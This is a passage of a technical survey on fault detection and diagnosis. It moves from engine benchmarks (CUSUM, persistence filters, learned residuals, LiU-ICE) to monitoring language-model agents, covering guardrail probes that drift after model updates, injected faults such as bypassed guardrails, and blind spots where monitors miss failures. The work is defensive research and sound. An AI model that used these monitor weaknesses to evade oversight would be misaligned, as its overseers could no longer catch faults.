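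### Adding up evidence over time

A fault may be too small to stand out in any one sample but still shift every sample in the same direction. Jung (2019), in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, mentions the cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which Page published in 1954, as an alternative to a plain threshold. For upward shifts, it computes

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t) − k),

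starting from S = 0, and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes the sum fall back towards zero while the system is healthy. A second sum that uses −r(t) detects downward shifts.

Suppose the residual contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and a fault shifts its mean from 0 to 1. The first two columns of figures below compare a plain threshold of 3 to a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The last column shows what happens in a healthy system if model error shifts the mean by 0.6.

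| Test | Samples between false alarms | Samples to detect the fault | Samples between false alarms with model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 3 | 740 | 44 | 120 |
| CUSUM | 940 | 10 | 26 |

CUSUM finds the fault four times faster than the other method and raises fewer false alarms when the model is accurate. If the model is biased, CUSUM raises more false alarms than the other method, because it accumulates the bias just as it accumulates a fault.

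To prevent this, k must be at least as large as the largest possible bias, d. A fault is then certain to make the sum grow only if f − d is greater than d, so the limit is again 2d. CUSUM can detect small faults because it averages out noise, but it can't distinguish a small persistent fault from a persistent model error of the same size.

A simpler option is a persistence filter, which ignores threshold crossings unless enough of them occur close together. In *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues take 20 samples a second from a car engine and declare a fault when at least 80% of the last 140 samples are above the threshold. If each sample had a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold through noise alone, independently of the others, the filter would almost never raise a false alarm.

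The filter delays every alarm by at least 5.6 seconds, the time it takes to collect 112 such samples. Weaker faults can take far longer to report: one leak exceeded the threshold so irregularly that the filter reported it only in the last 14% of the time it was present. Coursey and colleagues suggest that requiring samples to be above the threshold for 50% of the last three seconds might have caught the leak earlier, but with more false alarms. Like CUSUM, a persistence filter does not protect against lasting model errors.

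### Residual generators learned from healthy data

Engineers often know which quantities in a machine affect each other but not the exact equations. A neural network can then learn the missing functions from recordings of healthy operation. Jung tried this on a simulation of two connected water tanks with four sensors. He used structural analysis to find seven sets of equations, each with more equations than unknowns, and each set determined the inputs and internal layout of one network.

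Jung then simulated two faults that were not in the networks' training data. A leak in the first tank strongly affected two residuals. The only equations these residuals shared were those for the tank's water level and its outflow sensor, so the diagnosis narrowed the fault down to those two places. A third residual should also have reacted but didn't, possibly because its network was not accurate enough.

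The second fault was a blockage in the outflow of the second tank. Two residuals again narrowed the fault to two possible locations. A third residual jumped when the blockage began, then returned to normal. Detecting that jump would have shown which location was correct, but a persistence filter might well have discarded it.

The layout alone does not guarantee the right pattern. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that networks learn correlations, which may differ from physical relationships. Suppose a residual receives two signals that always rise and fall together in healthy operation, but only the first affects the quantity it predicts. The network may learn to use the second, and the residual will then react to the wrong sensor's faults and miss those it was built to detect. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest adding recordings of faults that the residual should ignore to the training data,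 since these count as healthy data for that part of the system.

A learned residual is also valid only for conditions like those in its training data. An equation such as Ohm's law still holds at a current nobody has tested, but a network has to extrapolate, and if it does so poorly, the residual becomes large even though nothing is broken.

### Networks that estimate their own uncertainty

Mohammadi and colleagues address this by training several networks for each residual. Each network predicts both a value and a variance, which describes the noise it expects. The combined prediction is the average of the values. Its variance is

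σ² = (average of the predicted variances) + (variance of the predicted values).

The first term measures noise, and the second measures how much the networks' predictions differ. Suppose two networks predict 9.9 and 10.1, each with a variance of 0.04. The variance of their predictions is 0.01, so σ² is 0.05. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.58σ = 0.58. If the networks predict 8 and 12 for an unfamiliar input, the second term is 4, and the threshold rises to about 5.2. When this term exceeds a limit set from the training data, the method gives no verdict.

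The researchers tested each part separately on data from a real car engine. A false alarm here means the system ruled out "no fault" when there was no fault, and a missed detection means it kept "no fault" as a candidate when there was a fault.

| Threshold | Withholds verdicts on unfamiliar data | False alarms | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | no | 2.5% | 34.6% |
| Fixed | yes | 2.3% | 37.0% |
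| Adaptive | no | 0.5% | 35.9% |
| Adaptive | yes | 0.5% | 38.4% |

The adaptive threshold accounts for almost all of the improvement. Withholding verdicts had little effect on these false alarms and increased missed detections. But it reduced alarms from residuals that should not have responded to the fault from 0.73% to 0.41%, which helps avoid naming the wrong component. In a truck's exhaust-treatment system, using both methods together cut false alarms from 15.0% to 3.7% but raised missed detections from 36.5% to 50.9%.

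A fault often produces unfamiliar data, so a system that withholds verdicts on such data may fail to report the fault. The system can also issue a verdict when it should withhold one, because the networks all learn from the same recordings and can agree on a wrong prediction. An abnormal signal may not make them disagree if that signal had little influence on their predictions during training.

### The LiU-ICE engine benchmark

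*The LiU-ICE Benchmark* (Jung, Frisk and Krysander, 2024) is a public benchmark that shows how these methods perform on a real machine, a four-cylinder turbocharged petrol engine on a test bench at Linköping University in Sweden. Of the ten signals, eight come from sensors for pressures, temperatures, air flow, engine speed and throttle position. The other two are commands for the fuel injection and for the valve that controls the turbocharger.

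The benchmark has four types of fault. In three of them, a sensor reads 5% to 20% too high or too low. These sensors measure intercooler pressure, intake manifold pressure and air flow. The fourth fault is a leak in the intake manifold through a hole of 4 or 6 millimetres. The researchers inject the sensor faults into the engine's control computer, which reacts to the false readings, so a sensor fault can change how the engine runs.

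The model that comes with the data has 94 equations in 90 unknowns but no parameter values. Structural analysis, which always gives a best case, finds that all four faults are detectable and isolable from one another. Each of the 25 recordings covers the same standard driving cycle of about 30 minutes, which begins with urban driving and ends on the motorway. Two recordings have no faults. In the others, the faults begin about two minutes in and last until the end.

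Coursey and colleagues won the 2025 competition based on this benchmark. Their system detects faults with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the signals and then reconstructs them. They trained it on the two fault-free recordings. The system treats a large reconstruction error as a possible fault and raises an alarm only if the error passes the persistence filter. The alarm then stays on for the rest of the recording.

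A separate part of the system isolates the fault. Four small networks each predict one signal from others, which were chosen by structural analysis. The team first compared the networks' errors with thresholds and looked up the resulting pattern in a signature matrix, but noise and the lack of data made the results unreliable. They replaced the matrix with a classifier trained on the recordings of faults, which they found worked better than thresholds or CUSUM.

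On the supplied data, the system detected faults 87% of the time they were present, with no false alarms. It gave the correct fault an average probability of 73.8%. The organisers then tested it on a new city driving cycle, with the three sensor faults but no leaks. The last two columns of the table give the average probability assigned to the correct fault.

| Test data | False alarms, new cycle | Detection, new cycle | Correct fault, supplied data | Correct fault, new cycle |
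|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 91.3% | – | – | – |
| Intercooler pressure sensor | 39.3% | 100% | 83% | 89% |
| Manifold pressure sensor | 38.8% | 100% | 73% | 50% |
| Air-flow sensor | 73.1% | 100% | 77% | 61% |

Overall, the system gave the correct fault an average probability of 66.2%, compared with 77.6% for the same three faults on the supplied data. It always gave its first choice a probability of 100%, so these averages are in effect the share of the time it named the right fault.

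### Why detection broke and isolation held up better

An autoencoder detects faults because it reconstructs unfamiliar data badly. Fault-free city driving was also unfamiliar, so the autoencoder reconstructed that badly too. The errors lasted long enough to pass the persistence filter, and after that the alarm could not switch off. The 91.3% false alarm rate therefore means the alarm came on after about 9% of the fault-free driving and stayed on.

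This also makes the perfect detection rate less impressive than it looks. Any false alarm that started before the fault was still on when the fault began, and the scoring counted it as a detection.

The team's own tests could not have revealed the problem because they included no new conditions. The team had kept seven recordings of faults out of the tuning, and the system detected on average 90% of the faults in these, slightly more than in the whole set. But the recordings came from the same driving cycle as the training data. The team measured the false alarm rate of zero on the part of each recording before the fault, which was always the same first two minutes of that cycle.

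Isolation probably held up better for several reasons. The autoencoder learned how all its signals behave together, which depends partly on how someone drives the car. Each isolation network learned the relationship between only a few signals, chosen using the physics of the engine, and that relationship is more likely to stay the same in city traffic. The classifier also had examples of the faults, and it only had to decide which fault fitted best, not whether the errors were large enough to indicate one.

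The scoring also helped, because it measured isolation only while a fault was present. The system therefore lost no isolation points for naming a component during fault-free driving, although each of those false alarms would have directed an operator to a healthy part or, at best, reported an "unknown" fault. Results also varied widely around the average, and the system named the manifold pressure sensor correctly only half the time.

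### The six solutions of 2024

*A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) compares the six entries in an earlier competition that used the same engine. The teams received one fault-free recording and seven with faults. The organisers then tested their systems on 17 other recordings, with different fault sizes and weather but the same driving cycle.

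| Solution | Approach | False alarms | Detection | True fault ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small neural networks with adaptive thresholds | 7.8% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
| 2 | Simple equations with continually updated coefficients | 0.0% | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| 3 | Comparing the distribution of signals with past examples | 41.6% | 84.5% | 48.8% |
| 4 | Learned models with fixed thresholds and a persistence rule | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.0% |
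| 5 | Deep neural network classifier | 69.5% | 87.4% | 37.2% |
| 6 | Autoencoders with classifiers | 63.8% | 78.6% | 42.3% |

All six solutions detected most faults, so they differ mainly in false alarms and isolation. The three with the most false alarms were also the worst at ranking the true fault first. Jung and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to air pressure and temperature outside the range of the training data, since both affect how an engine runs.

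Solution 4 had far fewer false alarms than solution 1, even though its thresholds were fixed. It smoothed its residuals over many seconds and raised an alarm only when there had been more than six threshold crossings and they made up over 70% of the samples since the first crossing. On the supplied recordings, it took between 4 and 39 seconds to detect a fault. When it could not isolate a fault, it usually reported the fault as unknown instead of naming the wrong one.

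Solution 1 was sensitive to the direction of a fault. Its training data for the manifold pressure sensor contained only readings that were too low, and it isolated this fault poorly when the readings were too high. Its developer had first tried, without success, to use the fault patterns from structural analysis. Several sets of equations used the same measurements but were supposed to react to different faults, and a network given only the measurements cannot reproduce that difference.

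Solution 5 shows how misleading an internal test can be. Its team drew training and test samples from the same recordings, in which neighbouring samples are a twentieth of a second apart. On this test, isolation accuracy was between 80% and nearly 100%, depending on the fault, and the false alarm rate was between 8% and 16%. In the competition, isolation accuracy was 37.2% and the false alarm rate was 69.5%. Pill, Jung and colleagues report in *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks* that results on the training data were generally too optimistic in the 2024 round.

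Solution 2 was the simplest and the best at isolation. One of its four equations predicts the intercooler pressure from the throttle position and its square. The system keeps re-estimating the coefficients from recent data and looks for unusual values among them. Jung and colleagues mention it as an approach that may be less sensitive to outside conditions. It reacts slowly because the estimates draw on roughly the last one to three minutes of driving.

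Solutions 2 and 4 did not have to cope with a new driving cycle, so their results don't show that they would have beaten the 2025 winner. The winner's total score was 71.2%, and the runner-up's was 60.5%.

Coursey and colleagues suggest retraining the autoencoder on the new cycle, but acknowledge that the next unfamiliar condition would cause the same problem. The same would happen with monitors of language-model agents, because users keep finding new tasks for the agents. For the longer term, Coursey and colleagues propose a detector that keeps learning from data it classifies as healthy. Because the detector would select its own training data, it could gradually come to treat a slowly growing fault as normal.

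## Finding a reference for what a learned agent should do

The teams in the LiU-ICE competitions had to learn many of their functions from data, but they could use physics to work out which signals are related. For an agent that answers customers or edits code, nobody can write down even those relationships. Four things can replace the missing equations: written rules, a predictor trained on healthy runs, a fault-free run of the same input, and a frozen earlier version of the agent. An operator with a fleet can also compare an agent with its peers, as the next section describes.

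### Normal behaviour as a distribution

A healthy language-model agent's behavior varies more than a healthy engine's when the input stays the same. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested six language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 19 office tasks such as finding an email or booking a meeting. Each model did each task ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools always returned the same result for the same request, so all the variation came from the models.

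How similar two runs are depends on what one compares. To compare the order of tools, Yagubyan counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. If one run searches, reads and sends, and another searches, reads twice and sends, their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The average similarity was 0.87 for tool sequences, but only 0.69 for the arguments the models passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates. The final text was identical less than 5% of the time.

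A residual therefore has to use features that stay fairly constant from one healthy run to the next. A monitor that compared final answers word for word would raise an alarm on nearly every healthy run. Runs were also correct more often where a model's tool sequences were consistent (90.2%) than where they varied more (61.2%). Consistent arguments did not predict success, but a monitor that ignores arguments would miss some serious faults, such as a wrong email address.

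Normal behaviour also depends on the task and the model. Vague requests lowered the similarity of arguments from 0.72 to 0.52. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 3.3 different tool sequences per task, compared with 1.6 to 2.2 for the other five models. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences in ten runs of the same agent on the same input.

The reference is therefore a probability distribution,

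p(run | task, tools, model version),

and the residual measures how unusual a run is under it. Changing anything to the right of the bar changes what is normal.

Estimating the distribution takes many runs. Suppose an operator has n healthy runs of a task, gives each a score for how unusual it is, and raises an alarm if a new run scores higher than all of them. If the new run is healthy and comes from the same distribution, the probability of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1). That is about 9% with ten healthy runs, and lowering it to 1% takes 99 runs.

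A learned agent can fail a run without having a fault. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports success rates of 81.4%, 61.4% and 53.8% for three learned robot policies with no fault injected. If runs are independent, a policy that normally succeeds 61.4% of the time has about a 6% chance of failing three in a row, so three failures are only weak evidence that the policy has changed.

### The body has equations, the policy does not

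For a robot or a vehicle, physics supplies part of the reference. The learned policy π turns an observation o into a command a, and the body turns the command into motion:

a(t) = π(o(t))

s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t))

Here s is the state of the body, such as its joint angles and speeds. Sensors measure s, the command sent by the controller is known, and physics gives F. The second equation therefore has no unknowns, and the difference between measured and predicted motion is a residual. *CAPABLE* (2026) similarly defines a robot fault as a change in how the state responds to an action while the policy stays fixed.

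Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres is travelling at 10 metres per second with its front wheels turned by 3°. If the tyres don't slip, it should turn at 10·tan(3°)/2.8 = 0.187 radians per second, or 10.7° per second. If the gyroscope reads 7° per second, something is wrong with the steering, the speed sensor, the gyroscope or the grip of the tyres. But if the policy steers towards a cyclist and the car turns exactly as commanded, the residual (the difference between the measured and predicted turn rates) is zero, so this check doesn't detect the policy's error.

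The first equation gives no comparable check, because computing π(o) again gives the same command whether or not it was sensible. Repeating the computation could expose a hardware error in the computer, but exposing a bad policy would require a second way of finding the right command, and none exists.

Diagnosis of a robot's body can identify which joint is faulty. In *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026), a robot hand's controller receives signals that compare its commands with the hand's response. These signals reveal a faulty joint without any fault label. *FT-WBC* (2026) trains a network on labelled joint faults to estimate the probability that each of a legged robot's 12 leg joints is faulty, using the robot's own body sensors.

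Designers fall back on the policy's past behaviour as a reference. *FailureSpot* sets its alarm threshold using successful runs held out of training, and varies the threshold over the course of a task. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that researchers generally calibrate such detectors under the original conditions, although conditions change in deployment.

A software agent's tools, servers and network connections are something like a body, and ordinary monitoring can find errors and delays in them. But according to *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), looking for abnormal patterns in system logs is not adequate for failures specific to agents, such as a hallucinated plan.

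### Written rules and deterministic checks

Some of what an agent should do is already written down, for example in company policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a customer-service agent for a simulated airline. The agent's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

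Reddy and colleagues turned four of the airline's rules into short programs called gates. Before the agent changes a booking, a gate checks the proposed change against the database and blocks it if it breaks the rule. The gates raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a larger repeat gave nearly the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

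A gate can also be wrong. The gate for cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked a request, but another gate was right only 5% of the time. In the terms of the three-agent example, the fault was in g when that second gate wrongly blocked a request.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses checks that come closer to analytical redundancy. One check adds up the figures the tools returned and compares the sum with the total the agent reported. If the tools returned 40, 25 and 60 and the agent reported 135, the residual is 135 − 125 = 10. A second check tests whether the agent made every tool call the task requires, and a third tests whether each tool result has a form the tool can produce.

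These checks need no training or threshold, and they point to a specific error. But each covers only the relation it encodes. If a tool returns 52 instead of 25 and the agent adds correctly, the two totals still agree. Dubey concludes that finding a wrong but plausible value requires an outside reference.

Rules that judge one action at a time also miss patterns across actions. In an example from *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026), one transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same account may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit. A rule that tracks earlier actions could catch this, but someone has to think of the pattern first. Rules may also need rewriting for each agent. *Cadence* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that finds loops and skipped phases quickly and precisely, but needs manual changes for every new agent because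 each has its own set of actions.

### A predictor trained on healthy runs

A predictor learns what usually comes next in a healthy run, so it needs no list of rules. The residual is its prediction error. Dubey built one that uses three channels of signals, all visible from outside the model. At each step, 32 numbers summarise the agent's text, 4 describe how uncertain the model was about its words, and 7 describe the agent's action, including the time taken and any error.

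The predictor is an echo-state network, whose internal connections are random and stay fixed. Dubey fits only the output layer, using healthy runs, and the fitting takes 1.7 seconds. At each step, the monitor divides the prediction errors by their usual size in healthy runs, takes the largest in each channel and squares it. It adds the result to a CUSUM for each channel and raises an alarm when any of the sums passes a threshold set on other healthy runs. Keeping the channels separate matters because averaging all 43 signals could hide a shift in the 4 uncertainty signals.

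Dubey collected 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, with agents built in three frameworks. The models were Qwen2.5 (7B and 3B), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of them among the strongest of 2026. Detection varied greatly with the type of failure and the dataset.

| Failure | Share detected in different datasets |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats the same steps | 48–100% |
| Tool errors pile up | 17–100% |
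| The agent abruptly changes its goal | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
| A tool result arrives garbled | 5–50% |
| The agent retrieves the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor is best at detecting faults that change what the agent does. An agent that gets the wrong document may read it, summarise it and answer just as it would with the right one. Dubey therefore added features of the content, such as whether a result is relevant to the query. Across ten datasets, these raised detection of content faults from 27% to 58%.

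No monitor of this kind detected slow changes of goal, because each step followed predictably from the one before. The monitor also needs time to accumulate evidence. When a run continued for at least nine steps after the fault, the monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a simpler method that judges each step separately. When the run continued for three steps or fewer, the difference was 9 points. On a dataset from another project, where 61% of failures ended within three steps, the monitor detected 4.8% of them.

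Dubey also ran the checks and the monitor on the same runs. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model selects words.

| Method | Temperature | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 0.2 | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Monitor | 0.2 | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Checks | 0.9 | 65% | 0 of 38 |
| Monitor | 0.9 | 40% | 6 of 38 (16%) |

With the check for missing tool calls included, the checks caught 96% of failures at both temperatures. Those results may be optimistic because Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in the low-temperature runs. On 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 54% of failures, or 93% with the check for missing calls, and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs.

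The comparison favored the checks because its tasks had totals to recompute and a known list of required calls, neither of which exists for a request to improve a paragraph. When a task has known relations like these, checks seem the better first choice. The monitor is more useful for failures that nobody has written a rule for.

An operator with access to a model's internals can build a reference from its activations, the numbers it computes while choosing an action. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, average the activations over successful runs and score each new run by how far its most distant step lies from that average. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The activation score reached 0.787, compared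 with 0.640 for transcript length and 0.551 for a comparison of the transcript's text.

Even so, most alarms would be false if failures were rare. If 5% of runs fail and the threshold flags 10% of successful runs, only a quarter of the alarms are correct. In 1,000 runs, there would be about 95 false alarms, 32 correct alarms, and 18 missed failures. If 1% of runs fail, 6% of alarms are correct. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person should review first.

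### What a new model does to the calibration

An update changes the model version in p(run | task, tools, model version), so the old reference describes an agent that is no longer running. Dubey tested this by calibrating a monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and using it on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and injected faults. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the faults were detectable and the old calibration was the problem.

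The monitor's performance also fell to chance when it was moved from the 7B to the 3B version of Qwen2.5. That result is harder to interpret because recalibration raised the AUROC only to 0.556, so the smaller model's failures may be harder to detect.

Sometimes a model update spoils only a detector's threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations and flags harmful prompts. They set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. They made 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks harmful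 prompts above harmless ones, never changed by more than 0.0058.

A uniform shift in all the scores can produce this result. If harmless prompts have normally distributed scores, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of them. If every score then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean and flags 15% of harmless prompts. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. An operator who checked only the AUROC after an update would miss the increase in false alarms.

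The remedy depends on what the update changed. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and recalibrated the threshold, which brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of their first phase. Recalibration would not have been enough for Dubey's monitor, which could no longer rank the runs and needed refitting. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds that fine-tuning often makes a probe out of date, while storing the model's weights at lower precision mostly does not. It recommends retesting monitors whenever the weights change.

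Other changes can have the same effect. Naagarajan and Streif's agents talked to a simulated customer. When they replaced GPT-4o as the customer with an open model, the AUROC of the text comparison fell from 0.805 to 0.547, although the agent was the same. The activation monitor was unaffected, but they still conclude that a reference made from activations no longer works when the agent changes.

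Recalibration requires healthy runs of the new version, and someone has to decide which runs are healthy. If the update introduced a fault and the operator calibrates on unfiltered runs, the fault becomes part of the reference. Selecting runs by their outcome, as Naagarajan and Streif do, prevents the most serious cases, but it requires an agent that succeeds often enough. Of the model families they tried on the customer-service tasks, only Llama 3.1 succeeded often enough.

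### A fault-free run of the same input

If the operator has a healthy run of the same task, they can compare the suspect run with it directly, which cancels much of the variation between tasks. AgentChaosBench, the benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tests how much this helps. It uses five systems of three to five agents each, which write SQL queries, books, social media posts and web pages, or help with recruitment. Each system runs on five inputs, once per input without a fault and once with each of ten injected faults, which gives 275 recorded runs, or traces.

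All the agents use Qwen3.5-9B, set to output its most likely word every time, which keeps random variation low. The researchers removed every label from the traces, then gave another language model one trace at a time and asked it to name the fault and the faulty component.

The models tested were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3-14B and the much larger DeepSeek-v4-pro. DeepSeek-v4-pro did best, but its first answer named the right type of fault in only 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for guessing. It got both the type and the component right in 22% of the traces where the fault had a location. The last column of the table shows how often the right type was among its top three answers.

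| Injected fault | What gives it away | Found, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool fails | error in the trace | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | error in the trace | 23 |
| Tool is slow | 15-second delay | 11 |
| Work goes to the wrong agent | different recipient from the healthy run | 10 |
| Another agent is slow | 15-second delay on top of variable work | 7 |
| Tool output is corrupted | different content from the healthy run | 4 |
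| Wrong tool runs | different tool from the healthy run | 3 |
| Agent repeats a tool call | at least three identical calls | 2 |
| Guardrail lets a forbidden request through | the policy | 1 |
| Response is too large | over 1.3 times the size in the healthy run | 0 |

The researchers then added the fault-free trace of the same input and reported results for the three Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-14B, the share of traces with the correct fault type among the top three answers rose by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and by 35 points for slow tools. Across all faults, the gain was 10.7 points, compared with 3.9 points for the smallest model. The fault-free trace did not help with bypassed guardrails, and results for corrupted output fell by 5 to 15 points.

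One healthy run of a deployed agent is seldom enough for comparison, because an agent's output is usually partly random. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), which flips bits in a model's weights, uses 8 to 13 clean runs of each task as its reference. Repeating a task can also be costly or harmful if the agent sends emails or spends money, so the operator may need a simulated copy of the agent's tools.

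Some robotics methods use earlier runs as the reference. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) runs the frozen policy in a fault-free environment and records the joint positions and speeds for comparison with later runs. *OGAM* (2026) chooses a past success with the same type of action and the most objects in common. For example, it can compare moving wine to a wine rack with moving an apple to the rack. It then stretches or compresses time to align the two runs, so working more slowly adds little to the measured difference, but a detour still counts.

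### Faults that break a relation the reference lacks

The results for paired traces follow the same logic as isolability in a machine. A healthy trace supplies relations such as "this tool call should take about as long as it did before" and "this response should be about the same size". A slow tool or an oversized response breaks one of them. A bypassed guardrail breaks a different relation,

verdict = policy(request),

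and neither trace contains the policy. The guardrail's answer was "pass" in the healthy run as well, so a false "pass" looks the same as a genuine one. On this evidence, a bypassed guardrail is not isolable from normal operation, just as a broken lamp is not isolable from an open switch. Adding more traces of the same kind would not help, but adding the policy could.

Corrupted output is a less clear case. The tool's output differs from the healthy run, but a healthy tool's output may also differ when the agent words its request differently. Distinguishing corruption from the effect of a reworded request requires knowing what the content should mean.

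Missing relations don't explain every error in the table. DeepSeek-v4-pro found only 2 of the 25 loops, even though the three identical calls in a loop are visible in a single trace and a one-line rule could count them. Stronger models could do better on such faults.

Later work suggests that they do. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on the newer model GPT-6.1 Sol, records from the submarine game Seaquest. Codex had written the programs that played the game, and the researchers had changed the game's rules in some runs. Codex reported a change in all 120 failing runs and in none of the unchanged ones.

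The same study directly tests the effect of missing relations. Codex had also written checks to run alongside its programs. These checks raised no alarm in 52% of the cases where a rule change cut a program's performance by more than half. One check tested whether reaching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. After a rule change made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so rescues fell to zero and the check never ran.

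Cao and colleagues then kept the programs unchanged and added relations for the checks to examine, each a statistic of one recorded variable. Adding relations chosen because they respond to the change reduced the share of missed failures from 52% to 4%, while adding the same number of unrelated relations left it at 50%. Adding 32 relations picked at random also reduced it to 4%, so an operator does not need to know in advance what will break.

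However, monitoring many variables can lead to more false alarms. A general monitor that learned the normal ranges of many variables missed only 5% of the Seaquest failures, but it raised false alarms in 69% of the cases where the rules had changed and the program still worked. A simple rule that watched the number of successes missed 7% of the failures and raised false alarms in 11% of those cases. The number of successes is closer to what the operator cares about than whether variables have left their normal ranges.

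In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, a program cannot observe whether its daily report is correct. The general monitor missed 61% of failures there because it did not record the formats and identities that had changed. Codex's own checks missed 95% in one set of programs. When the researchers told Codex that only a failed check would call it back, it wrote checks that compared the answers to independent requests. These checks missed no failures, and they gave a second way to obtain the same quantity, as analytical redundancy requires. Checks written by three weaker open models given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100%.

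### A frozen earlier version

An operator can also keep the previous version of an agent and run it on the same inputs as the new one, on the same day. Any difference in their behavior then comes from the update or from chance. Some of the tooling for this exists. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic kept old and new versions of its Claude research system running side by side during updates. Anthropic did this to avoid interrupting work in progress, not to diagnose faults.

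A frozen copy kept as a reference needs the agent's old memory, prompts and tool settings as well as the model's weights. Richard, Frase and colleagues point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) that an agent with a memory is no longer the same test object a week later, even if nobody has updated it.

A frozen version is most useful together with its own stored runs. Suppose the operator has a run of the old version from last month, and today runs both the old and new versions on the same input. The operator can compare these three runs in pairs, and has three faults to consider: a harmful update, a tool that has broken since last month, and an error that the agent has always made.

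| Comparison | Harmful update | Broken tool | Long-standing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version today, old version last month | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New version today, old version today | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Old version today, old version last month | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two columns differ, so the comparisons can distinguish a harmful update from a broken tool. The 0 for a broken tool in the second row is only approximate, because the new version may handle the broken tool better or worse than the old one. Each comparison also needs several runs to average out random variation.

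When the old version of an agent is the reference, an update that improves the agent produces the same pattern of residuals as one that harms it, so the operator needs a separate measure of success to tell them apart. A more serious limit is that comparing versions cannot detect a fault they share. If the agent has always misread the refund policy, the old and new versions agree and every residual is zero. Only a reference from outside the agent's own behaviour, such as a written rule or a person who knows the policy, can reveal that fault.

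## Comparing agents across a fleet

In peer comparison, an operator with many agents doing similar work uses the rest of the fleet as the reference for each one. This needs no equations, written rules or stored healthy runs, but it assumes that most agents are healthy at any given time. It suits agents that work separately but not interacting teams, where a fault in one agent can show up in another.

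### Subtracting the fleet median

The simplest residual for agent i is its reading minus the median of the fleet:

rᵢ = yᵢ − median(y₁, …, yₙ)

When the three agents report 10, 10 and 13, the median is 10 and the residuals are 0, 0 and 3. Subtracting the mean of 11 instead would give −1, −1 and 2, so the healthy agents would look slightly faulty. One faulty reading can shift the mean by any amount, but the median stays within the range of the healthy readings as long as more than half of the agents are healthy. If agents 2 and 3 are both faulty and report 13, the median is 13 and only agent 1, which is healthy, has a non-zero residual.

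Peer comparison cancels anything that affects all the agents equally. Suppose five delivery robots use 20, 21, 19, 20 and 27 watt-hours per kilometre in summer, and cold weather adds 6 to each figure. A monitor that compared each robot with its own summer figure would raise five alarms in winter. But the residuals from the median do not change, so the fifth robot is 7 above it in both seasons.

But that robot may be healthy and just work in a hilly district. One remedy is to compare its current distance from the median with its usual distance, so that only a change counts. If it is usually 7 above the median and is now 12 above, the residual is 5. A fault the robot has had from the start, however, then counts as normal.

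Another remedy is to predict each reading from the agent's working conditions c, such as slope and load, with a model ĝ fitted to the other agents:

rᵢ = yᵢ − ĝ(cᵢ)

The conditions must not include anything that a fault could change. If an operator predicts a software agent's running costs from its number of retries, a fault that causes retries raises the prediction along with the cost, and the residual stays near zero.

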